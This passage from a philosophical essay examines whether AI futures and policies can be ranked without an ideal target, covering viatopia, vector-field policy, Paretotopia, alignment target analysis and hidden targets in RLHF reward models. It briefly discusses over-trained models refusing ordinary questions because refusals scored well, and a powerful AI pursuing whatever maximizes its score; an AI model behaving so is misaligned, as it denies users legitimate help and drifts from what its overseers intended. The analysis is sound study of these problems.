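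MacAskill's guide is a list of "societal primary goods". Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list contains material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer. Many futures should remain possible, people should reflect on their values, better arguments should win debates, and all this should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

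The proposal therefore ranks states of society by how well placed they leave people to reach an excellent future. If one society has more of everything on the list than another, it ranks higher by dominance. But the items on the list conflict. MacAskill says piecemeal reform cannot settle whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down, to gain wisdom and security. His list does not settle this either, because it includes both abundance and low risk and he gives them no weights.

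A footnote defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This sets a threshold rather than a ranking. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 55% chance of the first and a 45% chance of the second has an expected value of 0.55 and passes despite its high catastrophic risk, while a society certain to reach a future worth 0.45 fails. For people who doubt that value can be measured like this, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Both versions refer to a near-best outcome, which may be an unstated ideal, but most of the practical advice comes from the list.

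Readers raised objections in comments on MacAskill's essay within a week of its publication. David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than utopia, and noted that the essay does not mention concentrations of power or wealth. A reader called Simon pointed out that piecemeal reformers probably pursue the same primary goods already, and asked for a case where the two approaches would recommend different actions. Tristan Katz thought a positive vision was the wrong framing for such a dangerous transition, and that the priority should be to delay it. Wei Dai objected to the conditions for steering, arguing that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most of them seem poorly equipped to reflect on their values, and that AI may not help. Dai suspected that viatopia would require a breakthrough in how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone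 to accept. Another reader, commenting on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, called the hope of a useful consensus itself utopian.

History partly answers Mathers's first question. Plato's ideal city looks grim to us, but we still want the health, knowledge and peace that people wanted in his time, so judgments about primary goods seem to have lasted better than descriptions of utopia. The conditions for steering have no such record, and Dai's objection to them seems serious. To arrange debates so that better arguments win, someone must be able to tell which arguments are better, and people who could do that reliably would need an intermediate stage much less. The omission of power is easier to fix, since MacAskill's earlier essay series, Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), lists preventing autocracy first among ways to keep options open.

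### Directions instead of destinations

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the position of each side in a political disagreement, without trying to settle the disagreement. They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point. Here each point is a political outlook, and the arrow shows which way someone with that outlook should move.

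Let X be the emphasis that someone thinks governments should put on some goal today, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The function f_Y(X) then gives the emphasis this person should want in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f_Y adds a fixed amount. If it adds 1 to the emphasis on economic equality, measured from 0 to 10, a libertarian might move from 2 to 3 and an egalitarian from 8 to 9. They still disagree, but both now want more emphasis on equality. The method is useful only if f_Y follows some pattern like this, so that each outlook doesn't need its own treatment.

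Bostrom and colleagues derive the arrows from facts about the situation:

- If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Someone who thinks a guaranteed income is too expensive today would then have less reason to oppose it.
- Building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Anyone who cares about fairness should therefore want her to share in the benefits.
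- Nobody knows who will come out on top. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, so they have a reason to want power spread widely.
- Digital minds may be cheap to copy, so we should pay more attention to how people treat them, and to what happens to elections if they can vote.

Comparing what a person should want now with what the same person should want later can settle which way to adjust a view, but not what the law should be. Suppose the law currently gives equality an emphasis of 5. The libertarian, after moving up to 3, still wants to reduce that emphasis, and the egalitarian, after moving up to 9, still wants to increase it. Their moves affect the law only if it is a compromise between them, in which case the midpoint of their positions rises from 5 to 6.

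A shared direction can also be bad. If AI gave each of two countries a stronger reason to harm the other, their shared direction would be to put more effort into attacking each other, which neither would welcome as a general policy. Bostrom and colleagues exclude such cases by testing whether the recommendation would still be desirable if it applied to everyone.

Considerations about how fast to develop AI conflict. Superintelligence might make it possible to stop ageing, so people who care most about their own survival, or their family's, may want it soon. People who care mainly about whether humanity eventually fulfils its potential lose much less from a delay. Bostrom and colleagues want fast progress but also want the world to take great care over safety. They want governments to be able either to act quickly or to slow AI down enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up, and do not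 choose between the two. They also favour a wide distribution of power, but want some body to be able to impose drastic measures, perhaps including intensive global surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.

*Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* says that its list of desirable features is incomplete, and a reader's *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* complains that the paper gives no clear estimate of what share of the important ones it includes. This matters because a missing feature may count against a policy that the listed ones favor. As with dominance, a longer list leaves fewer policies that do better on every feature.

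### Enough for nearly everyone

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could make it easier to choose a direction by making nearly everyone much richer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he looks for futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer to the present, which is an approximate form of Pareto dominance.

Suppose A and B each hold half of the world's resources, and each values resources by the logarithm of the amount, so that every tenfold increase is worth 1 point. Resources then expand. A can agree to an equal split or try to take 90%, at the risk of a conflict that leaves A with only what it had at the start. The last column of the table shows the minimum probability of conflict at which the equal split is at least as good for A.

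| Growth in resources | A's gain from an equal split | A's gain from 90% | Break-even risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 0.56 | 46% |
| 1,000 times | 3.00 | 3.26 | 8% |

Taking 90% instead of half is worth about 0.26 extra to A in every row, but A has more to lose when growth is higher. With thousandfold growth, an 8% risk of missing out is enough to make trying for 90% worse for A than accepting half, and a war that left A worse off than at the start would lower that threshold further. B would be much better off than today with either share, since 10% of the new total is 200 times what B has now. With growth of only 50%, a 10% share would leave B poorer than before.

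Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that the potential gains look smaller to people at today's incomes. Most people with $100,000 a year would care more about getting a second $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithm treats the two gains as equal. It also stresses that decision-makers must see the whole expansion as a single step. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings, and someone who looked only one doubling ahead would accept a risk of up to 46%. The argument therefore depends on people believing in the abundance before it arrives. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that serious policy discussion did not yet consider such growth, and he wanted researchers to prepare plans for when it did.

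If the argument works, it settles whether to fight over resources, but not how to divide them. An equal split and a 90–10 split are both far better than the present for both parties, but A prefers one and B the other, so Pareto dominance doesn't rank them. Drexler accepts a good deal of inequality. In one of his examples, billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. When Simon suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to viatopia, Toby Ord replied that an outcome can be Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing, even if one person has a wonderful life and 8 billion are miserable. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan.

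Some things people want do not become more plentiful as resources grow. Drexler concedes that status is relative, that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and that he has not dealt with the disruption that such technology would cause. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals like these, asks what would prevent a last scramble for position just before the abundance arrives. It also points out that a thousand times more land would not help two groups that claim the same holy site. So the argument seems strongest for conflicts over goods that AI can produce in quantity, and much weaker for conflicts over who will control the AI.

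Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* advises us to "backward-chain from positive outcomes", which means starting from a good future and working back to what we should do now. This requires describing a good future, but not the best one.

### Ruling out bad targets

Alignment target analysis can rule out a goal for AI without describing even a good future. An alignment target is whatever the designers of a powerful, independent AI are trying to make it pursue, and coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known example. The analyst asks what would happen if the designers succeeded completely. If the result would be a disaster, we should reject the target, even if we don't know of a better one. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which Chi wrote with Thomas Cederborg from Cederborg's earlier posts, proposes repeating this as scientists do, with someone suggesting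 a target, others looking for a fatal flaw, and someone then revising the target to try to avoid it.

Its main example is the version of coherent extrapolated volition described earlier, in which a random delegate decides everything if bargaining fails. Cederborg's analysis shows that the more harm people want to do, the more power they gain. Someone who wants only to live well has no comparable leverage. In the earlier example, 1% of people wanted to inflict a harm worth −100, which was enough to make the others give up everything. If the harm were worth only −10, the others would average at most 0.89 if talks failed, so they would have a reason to accept any deal worth more than that. At −50, they would average at most 0.49.

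The bargaining rule came from Nick Bostrom, who had proposed it for a single person unsure which moral theory is correct. The flaw hardly matters in that case, because moral theories seldom require harm to one another. But among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer. According to Chi and Cederborg, the flaw went unnoticed for years in a fairly prominent proposal.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post from January 2025, finds flaws in several alternatives:

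- We could drop the random delegate and have the AI choose whatever option beats every other in a majority vote. Then if 51% of people agreed about everything and had a mild preference for hurting the other 49% as much as possible, the AI would do it.
- We could give each person a utility function, scale the functions so that they all have the same variance, and add them up. But suppose Bob values exactly one option and finds all the others equally worthless. With N equally weighted options, scaling makes Bob's favourite worth about √N more to him than anything else. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the rest, the gap is only 2. With 8 billion such people against him, Bob wins once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and there are far more ways than that to design an AI.
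- We could keep the bargaining but allow only Pareto improvements. Among billions of people, however, anything a powerful AI does will make somebody worse off, and so will doing nothing. The rule therefore permits no action at all.

Drexler avoids this last problem by asking only that nearly everyone gain, but he then has to decide whose losses to disregard. The January 2025 post concludes more broadly that a safe target must give each person real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. If this is correct, it rules out every target that doesn't give people this influence, but it doesn't identify a good one.

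Alignment target analysis compares each target with a minimum standard rather than with other targets. It can rely on very widely shared judgments, such as that nobody should torture half of humanity because the other half would slightly prefer it. This is its main strength, and we think it makes the method's claims more secure than those of the other three proposals. But the method can only show what not to build. A target that has passed so far may still have a flaw nobody has found, as the bargaining version did for years.

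Chi and Cederborg doubt that we can count on having time to wait for a better target if every known one fails. A coalition of governments might use a limited AI to stop all rival projects and then, with an election approaching in one member country, rush to launch an AI aimed at the best target available. AI assistants might speed up the analysis, but an AI that helps us to achieve "what we want" needs some method of settling disagreements about what that is, and that method may determine the target without our noticing.

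Commenters on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* questioned how much the work would matter. One thought governments and armed forces would be extremely reluctant to hand power to an AI irreversibly. Another argued that nobody should ever build an independent AI of this kind. Cederborg's side replied that finding flaws would still help dissuade anyone tempted to build one. That seems right, but it does not show how much effort to spend on the work.

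### Climbing the wrong mountain

Sen used mountains to show that we can compare two heights without knowing which peak is the highest. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that such comparisons are not enough if we want to reach the highest peak, because the easiest way up from where we stand may lead away from it. Gerald Gaus later developed this point in detail.

Suppose society is now at 5. A small reform would take it to 6, and no further improvement would be possible from there. Another path leads down to 4 and then up to 9. If we compare only the next steps, we will correctly judge that 6 is better than 4, choose the reform, and never reach 9.

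Barrett gives two reasons why societies can be like this. First, reforms that are good separately may be bad together. For example, publishing the inner workings of AI models might help safety research, and letting AI agents act with little supervision might raise productivity, but doing both might help criminals most of all. Second, even when reforms are good together, the order in which we make them may matter. Licensing a few AI companies might make the world safer this year, but also make those companies powerful enough to block a better treaty later.

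The objection affects the four proposals differently. MacAskill raises it against piecemeal reform, which he likens to an algorithm that always steps uphill. But his own lost hikers could make the same mistake, since the nearest high ground may be a hill with a poor view and no route onward. We can also go wrong with the vector field if we follow each arrow a short way without asking where the route leads. A path that dips to 4 leaves people worse off for a time, so it counts as Paretotopian only if we judge it as a whole. The objection applies less to alignment target analysis because that concerns what happens after an AI has taken charge, when there may be no further steps.

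We can choose the better path in the example without knowing the best possible future. Knowing that 9 is better than 6 and that we can reach 9 is enough to reject the small reform, even if there is a peak at 12 somewhere else. The mistake was to compare single steps instead of whole paths. The objection is compatible with Sen's view in this respect, but it requires much more foresight than his examples do.

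Limited foresight is also a problem for anyone who aims for the ideal. Barrett points out that we would have to know which institutions would be best, whether we could ever achieve them and which steps lead towards them. Even the most talented forecasters do little better than chance on social questions more than about ten years ahead. The ideal may also change as technology changes or as people learn more about justice, so we might make sacrifices for an ideal that we later abandon. In the example, suppose the second path reaches 9 with probability p and otherwise leaves us stuck at 4. Its expected value is 4 + 5p, so it exceeds 6 only if p is above 40%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a plan that depends on how society will respond to superintelligence.

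### The price of keeping options open

We can reduce the danger by choosing reversible steps that help us learn. Barrett recommends reforms that make a society better at improving, whatever it later decides to improve. Governments can pass laws that expire unless renewed, and different regions can try different institutions. A society that experiments will never be ideal, because some of the experiments will be bad, but it may be a better goal than anyone's current idea of perfection. Doctors reason similarly in a pandemic. If one of several new drugs works and the others may be harmful, running trials is better than giving everyone the most promising one, even though trials rule out the ideal outcome of giving everyone the right drug immediately.

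In the mountain example, suppose the second path has a 30% chance of leading to 9. Taking it now has an expected value of 5.5, so the small reform, which leads to 6, looks better. But if we can stay at 5 until we find out where the path goes, we will reach 9 with a probability of 30% and take the reform otherwise, for an average of 6.9. Waiting is better than immediate reform as long as the delay loses us less than 0.9. If we have only an even chance of learning where the path goes, and would take the reform if we didn't, waiting is worth at most 0.45.

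So the value of an open option depends on what we expect to learn and on how much harm the delay does. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists as an assumption of viatopia that the benefit of learning more outweighs the harm of delay. Much of that harm falls on people who will die before a cure arrives, and it cannot be made up to them later. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run will think the same delay does little harm. People who disagree about speed, which the vector field left open, will therefore also disagree about how long to keep options open. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that we should perhaps aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never give a final answer about how to live. That would protect us from a final mistake, but open options can't lead to anything better if nobody is ever willing to use them.

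AI laws that are easy to repeal are easier to correct, but a worse government could also use that flexibility to repeal good laws. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible and to make the institutions that do so hard to overturn. These aims are consistent if we make a few rules rigid and leave the rest flexible, as constitutions do, but somebody has to choose the rigid rules, and that choice may itself be hard to reverse.

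Some options will close even if nobody intends it. *Better Futures* gives the example of space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever takes it first may be able to keep it forever. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Delaying settlement postpones this choice, but only if everyone agrees to wait or someone is strong enough to make them, and anyone that strong could also close other options.

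Temporary power can become permanent in a similar way. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first period and halves that chance in each later period. The probability that it never loses power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the chance stayed at 10%, the regime would be certain to fall eventually. MacAskill adds that rulers may think it reckless not to entrench their values, since their successors could be fascists.

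*Better Futures* therefore recommends active steps, such as making new global institutions explicitly temporary and trying to slow the growth of AI capabilities. To include the risk of inaction in the mountain example, suppose there is some chance that events will close both paths while we wait and leave us at 5. Even if waiting has no other downside and we are sure to learn the answer, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 47%.

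Finally, to say that one policy keeps more options open than another, we need a way to count options. Suppose the first policy leaves 100 possible futures, all nearly identical surveillance states, and the second leaves three, which differ in who holds power and how people live. The second seems to leave more choice, although it leaves fewer futures. As with scenarios, we can also change the count by dividing one possibility into several. Without counting, we can still say that a policy keeps more options open if it leaves every future the other leaves and at least one more. But this is another form of dominance, and it will rank few pairs of policies, because most important decisions about AI open some futures and close others. For example, restricting AI development keeps open futures in which people remain in control, but it may close those in which people now alive are cured of ageing.

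Some options are also not worth keeping. A world in which anyone can still build a doomsday weapon has one more option than a world in which nobody can. We therefore need at least a partial view of which futures are valuable. Levi's rule for choosing between unranked options suggests that we should keep a future open if it would be the best one on at least one standard we take seriously. This test would exclude the doomsday weapon and the 100 surveillance states, unless somebody can defend a standard that puts one of them first. It would keep both a future in which people remain in control and one in which a trusted AI governs, if each is best on some standard we accept. When we cannot keep both, the test does not determine which to give up.

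## Whether a partial ranking contains a hidden target

Even a policy of keeping options open depends on some view of which futures would be worth choosing later. A critic might conclude that nobody can rank AI policies without an ideal, and that people who claim to do so have only left theirs unstated. We can set out this objection in four steps:

1. A ranking needs a basis, meaning some reason why one option is better than another.
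2. The basis also determines which outcome would be best.
3. Anyone who accepts a basis that determines the best outcome has chosen that outcome as a target.
4. So anyone who ranks options has already chosen a target.

Barrett's argument that the ideal is redundant shows that we can apply our basic values without first describing the best society. But it does not answer the critic's objection that those values already determine which society is best.

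The first premise seems mostly right, although the basis for a ranking may be no more than a list of confident verdicts, such as that a world without slavery is better than an otherwise similar world with it. Such a list ranks only the pairs on it and any others that follow by transitivity, so it gives little help with new cases. To extend it, we have to decide which features of the old cases mattered, and in doing so we begin to form a standard.

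Premise 2 is false of many rankings. Some have no best outcome, as when adding one more happy person always makes a future better. More often, the basis for the ranking is too incomplete to determine which outcome is best. Someone who believes only that less torture is better can reject many futures, but has no view about which torture-free future is best.

The third premise wrongly assumes that people who use a ranking are aiming for whatever it implies is best. A coach who ranks sprinters by their times must agree that a time of zero would be the best possible, but is not trying to get anyone to achieve it. The premise is more plausible when an AI acts on the ranking. A powerful AI trained to get the highest score it can may pursue whatever outcome scores highest, even if nobody had that outcome in mind.

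So the argument fails as a general claim about outcomes. The critic can still argue that a partial ranking, even if it does not determine a best outcome, may commit us to complete standards of the kind we hoped to do without. A theorem from economics gives this claim some support.

### The multi-utility theorem

The intersection method takes a set of standards and produces a partial ranking. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that we can also go in the other direction, provided that the ranking covers gambles and meets certain conditions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the version for a finite number of outcomes. The ranking must be transitive, count every gamble as at least as good as itself, satisfy Independence and be continuous. (Continuity roughly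 means that if every gamble in a series is at least as good as q, so is the gamble that the series approaches.) There is then a set U of utility functions such that, for any gambles p and q:

p is at least as good as q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in the set. The ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent it.

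Suppose an official is comparing policies that may lead to catastrophe, muddling through or flourishing. We can set the utility of catastrophe at 0 and that of flourishing at 1, because the choice of scale makes no difference. To find the utility of muddling through, t, we ask her to compare muddling through with a gamble that leads to flourishing with probability p and to catastrophe otherwise. She prefers the gamble if p is above 80% and muddling through if p is below 50%, but cannot rank them in between. If she meets the theorem's conditions, she considers one policy at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every value of t from 0.5 to 0.8.

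This lets us rank policies she has never considered. Suppose one policy has a 30% chance of flourishing, a 60% chance of muddling through and a 10% chance of catastrophe, while another has chances of 45%, 25% and 30%. Their expected utilities are 0.3 + 0.6t and 0.45 + 0.25t. The first policy has the higher expected utility both when t is 0.5 (0.6 against 0.575) and when t is 0.8 (0.78 against 0.65), so it is better.

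The idea behind the proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether one gamble is at least as good as another depends only on the differences between their probabilities, so we can treat each comparison as a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. If two shifts each make things no worse, then combining them also makes things no worse. The shifts that make things no worse therefore form a cone. With three outcomes, this cone is a wedge in a plane, and continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. Two straight lines bound the wedge, and each line corresponds to a utility function. In the official's case, these are the functions with t = 0.5 and t = 0.8. With more outcomes, we may need infinitely many functions.

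The conditions exclude some rankings that people might reasonably hold. Suppose officials will not accept any increase in extinction risk, however small, in exchange for other benefits. Policies P and Q carry the same risk, and Q has greater benefits, so Q is better. If we mix P with any chance of a safer policy, the mixture is better than Q, but when that chance is zero, the mixture is just P, which is worse than Q. This jump violates continuity, so no set of ordinary utility functions can represent the ranking.

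The form of continuity matters too. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) showed in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that when there are infinitely many outcomes, a weaker form used by earlier writers does not guarantee that a suitable set of functions exists. The theorem also does not apply to people who give up Independence, as Lederman considered doing to keep Negative Dominance. And it takes probabilities as given, but under deep uncertainty a gap in the ranking may come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete values, or both.

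### From a set of functions to a target

For rankings that meet the conditions, the theorem seems to support much of the critic's case, because any such ranking is equivalent to a set of complete standards, no matter how cautious we are about ranking gambles.

But the official's ranking fits many candidate standards, and they can lead to different rankings of the same options. A 65% chance of flourishing, with catastrophe otherwise, is better than muddling through if t is 0.5 and worse if t is 0.8. Her ranking doesn't favour either value over the other, so it would be a mistake to say that she is secretly aiming at one of them.

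Her ranking is not neutral, though. If the correct value of t is 0.3, muddling through is worse than a 40% chance of flourishing, and she has ranked that pair the wrong way round. Every function in her set also puts flourishing first, so she has an ideal outcome even though she has no single ideal standard. One way to tell how much of a target a ranking contains is to find the best outcome on each function and check whether it is the same for all of them. For Patricia, some functions would put the artist's life first and others the banker's.

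The set of functions that represents the official's ranking also need not be her justification for it. She ranks gambles as if she consulted every function in the set, but she may never have thought about any of them. She may only have considered how bad a catastrophe would be and found that she could not be more precise. Different sets can also represent the same ranking. The two functions with t = 0.5 and t = 0.8 give the same verdicts as the whole range between them, since any value in between is a weighted average of the two. If she did base her ranking on the functions, there should be a fact about whether the one with t = 0.65 is among them, but we cannot determine this from her ranking.

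The critic could answer that we can hold her to the functions whatever she consulted. That is fair if we want to predict her choices or check them for consistency. Whether it shows anything more depends on why her ranking has gaps. If the gaps come from vagueness, we can naturally call the functions candidate standards, but if the gaps are real, no function in the set is correct.

### Where a target can enter unnoticed

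The theorem does not show that every partial ranking contains a single target, but people can still introduce one without noticing, for example when they combine individuals' rankings into a group's. Danan and colleagues study societies in which both the individuals' rankings and the society's may be incomplete. They assume that if everyone considers one gamble at least as good as another, society does too. Given a technical condition, each of society's utility functions is then a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each individual's set. But society's ranking can be complete even if no individual's is. A government could pick one function for each citizen and one set of weights, and the resulting ranking would respect every unanimous preference while being a complete standard that no citizen holds.

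The choice of criteria can also hide a target. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a rule for comparing answers to legal questions. If the documents supplied contain the answer, the rule checks whether each response attempts one, then whether the documents fully support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. The first difference settles the comparison, so a fully supported answer that is wrong beats a correct one that goes beyond the documents. If the documents do not contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that tries. The rule discards ties, which leaves 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. The criteria and their order specified a perfect answer before anyone compared responses, even though the result looks like a collection of separate verdicts. That answer may be the right target for legal work.

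Omitting a criterion can affect a ranking as much as including one. If officials score AI policies on safety, benefit and room for correction, but not on who ends up with power, two policies with the same scores count as equally good even if one produces a dictator.

Whoever sets a pass mark can choose which policy ranks higher, but pass marks are easy to overlook because they look like modest requirements. In the earlier example, raising the mark from 4 to 5 put policy X ahead of Y, and raising it to 7 would put Y back in front.

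Descriptions of outcomes may matter most, since people usually settle them before the ranking starts. The official's three outcomes were catastrophe, muddling through and flourishing, names that already imply a ranking. Suppose everyone is rich and healthy but an AI makes all the important decisions. Some people would call this future flourishing and others would call it catastrophe. If an analyst classifies it without asking the official, she will be ranking policies by the analyst's values, however careful she is about t.

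Some words also refer to a standard without stating it, such as "near-best" in MacAskill's definition of viatopia. "Aligned" raises a similar problem. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that to ask whether a system is aligned, we need to know for whom, to what degree and by what standard. One test is whether we can replace the word with a description that does not mention the best, such as "Nobody is hungry, and people can vote out their leaders." If we cannot do this for "near-best", we are probably relying on an ideal.

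### Varying the choices

We cannot avoid making these choices, but we can find out how much a ranking depends on them. We list the choices behind the ranking and the alternatives a reasonable person might have preferred, then redo the ranking under each alternative. Verdicts that stay the same under all of them do not depend on a particular target within that range. For verdicts that change, we can say which choice they depend on.

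In the four-policy example, we required each criterion to carry at least a quarter of the weight, but we gave no reason for choosing a quarter. The table shows how high the minimum has to be for each verdict to hold. (It cannot be more than a third, at which point the weights are equal.)

| Verdict | Lowest minimum weight |
|---|---|
| Fast is better than Closed | none needed |
| Staged is better than Closed | 10% |
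| Staged is better than Fast | 22.2% |
| Slow is better than Closed | 23.8% |
| Staged is better than Slow | 28.6% |
| Slow is better than Fast | 30% |

Staged ranks above Fast if the minimum is 25%, but not if it is 20%. Someone who wanted Staged to win outright could have proposed a minimum of 30%, which sounds just as impartial as 25%.

We can also vary the scores. Fast stays ahead of Closed on every criterion as long as each score is off by less than half a point. With a minimum weight of 25%, Staged could lose its lead over Fast if each score is off by just over an eighth of a point. We therefore need much better evidence to rank Staged above Fast than to rank Fast above Closed, although both rankings looked equally definite before we varied the scores.

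Varying one thing at a time is not enough. Staged is still better than Closed if we lower the minimum weight to 15%, or if we keep it at 25% and double everyone's scores for benefit. But if we make both changes and put 70% of the weight on benefit, Closed is ahead by 11.8 to 11.6.

The critic will say that we have only moved the target, because someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. This is correct, and no verdict holds under every conceivable alternative. Dominance no longer ranks even Fast and Closed against each other if we add a criterion for keeping dangerous methods secret. The check applies a form of the intersection method to ways of building a ranking.

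But the check also produces conditional verdicts, which don't require a target. Given the scores, Staged beats Slow if every criterion deserves at least 28.6% of the weight. People who disagree about the weights can all accept this and use it to identify what they need to argue about.

### Training AI on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a useful test of the hidden-target objection, because raters only have to choose the better of two responses. Developers then fit a reward model that scores each response, and train the AI to produce high-scoring responses.

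Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that this process improves AI models without anyone describing an ideal. Raters say which response is better or less harmful, not how far each is from perfect. Developers fix failures as they discover them, write rules that mostly list things to avoid, and expect to keep revising both. Pattison compares this to climbing out of a pit, which we can do by many routes without knowing where the highest mountain is. In the version published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison treats the success of these methods as evidence against the philosophical view that we must specify the ideal first.

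He considers the reply that a system must have learned an ideal if it can apply the raters' judgments to new cases. He answers that it may have learned only what to avoid. For example, a model can learn to avoid racist responses without any picture of an equal society. He also notes that models give different moral answers in different languages, which they presumably would not do if they applied one consistent principle.

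Pattison cites the fact that too much of this training makes models stop answering questions as evidence that they learn to avoid harm and not to pursue justice. We think this example counts against him. Refusals scored well because they hardly ever do harm, so enough training led the models to refuse. Silence was close to the target that the training had set, even though nobody wanted a silent assistant. Inconsistent answers do not show that there was no target either, since a model may optimize a single score imperfectly, and the score itself may not match any moral principle.

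Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Pattison calls a method ideal if its users set out to describe perfection before they act, and he thinks most developers don't do this. He can be right about that even if their methods produce a target anyway. He also accepts that ideals may become useful when AI systems plan over long periods, promote well-being instead of just avoiding harm, or deal with deep moral conflicts.

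### How one score fills the gaps

The target appears when developers fit the score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater chooses response a over response b with this probability:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the two responses' scores. If one response scores 1 point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. The scores rank every pair of responses, including pairs on which raters disagree.

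*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the ranking this produces when raters differ and the data do not show who made each choice. If every pair is equally likely to be compared and there are enough data, the scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others on average.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each number in the table is the share of raters who prefer the response on the left to the one at the top.

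| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The raters agree unanimously only that B is better than C, so the intersection method would not rank A against either. Fitting a single score ranks A against both, but the result depends partly on which responses the developers happened to include. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%.

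The score also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of users will prefer a response that leaves it out. They prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

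So the critic's claim of a hidden target is true of the reward model but not of the raters. The raters shared only a very incomplete ranking. The developers turned it into a complete standard, possibly without noticing, and then trained an AI to do as well as possible by it.

Other ways of fitting the scores change the target without removing it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that accepts incomplete preferences. Compared with the standard fit, it less often breaks the conditions that a ranking should respect unanimous preferences and should follow the majority on each pair whenever the majorities are consistent. In our example, a score that met both conditions would put A first instead of B. That may be an improvement, but the ranking is still complete, and it overrides the 40% who put A last.

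*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a different approach. It treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for AI policies that can't be improved for one group without making them worse for another. If each response were a policy, this approach would exclude C and keep both A and B. The result is much closer to a partial ranking, but someone still has to choose which policy to use.

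We also need to find out which preferences the groups have, and comparing pairs of responses may not be enough. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then divides the raters equally. The same would happen if all six possible orders were equally common, but then a third of raters would put B first, and in the first case nobody does. If each rater compares only one pair, we cannot tell these populations apart. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that pairwise choices cannot identify raters' underlying preferences when each rater supplies limited data, however many raters there are, but that rankings of three or more responses can, even if they are incomplete. Its method then produces one AI policy by minimizing the largest regret of any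 group, which is another choice of standard.

### Letting raters leave pairs unranked

Developers usually require raters to choose between options before fitting scores. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to an AI that learns from her. She may choose at random, and so reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again.

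Suppose Patricia chooses the artist's life over the banker's half the time, and still chooses it half the time when it comes with an extra $1,000, but always prefers the better-paid artist's life to the ordinary one. On the Bradley–Terry model, the first two answers imply that all three lives have the same score, while the third implies that the two artist's lives have different scores. The AI has to treat some of her answers as mistakes, although they are what we should expect from someone with a gap in her preferences.

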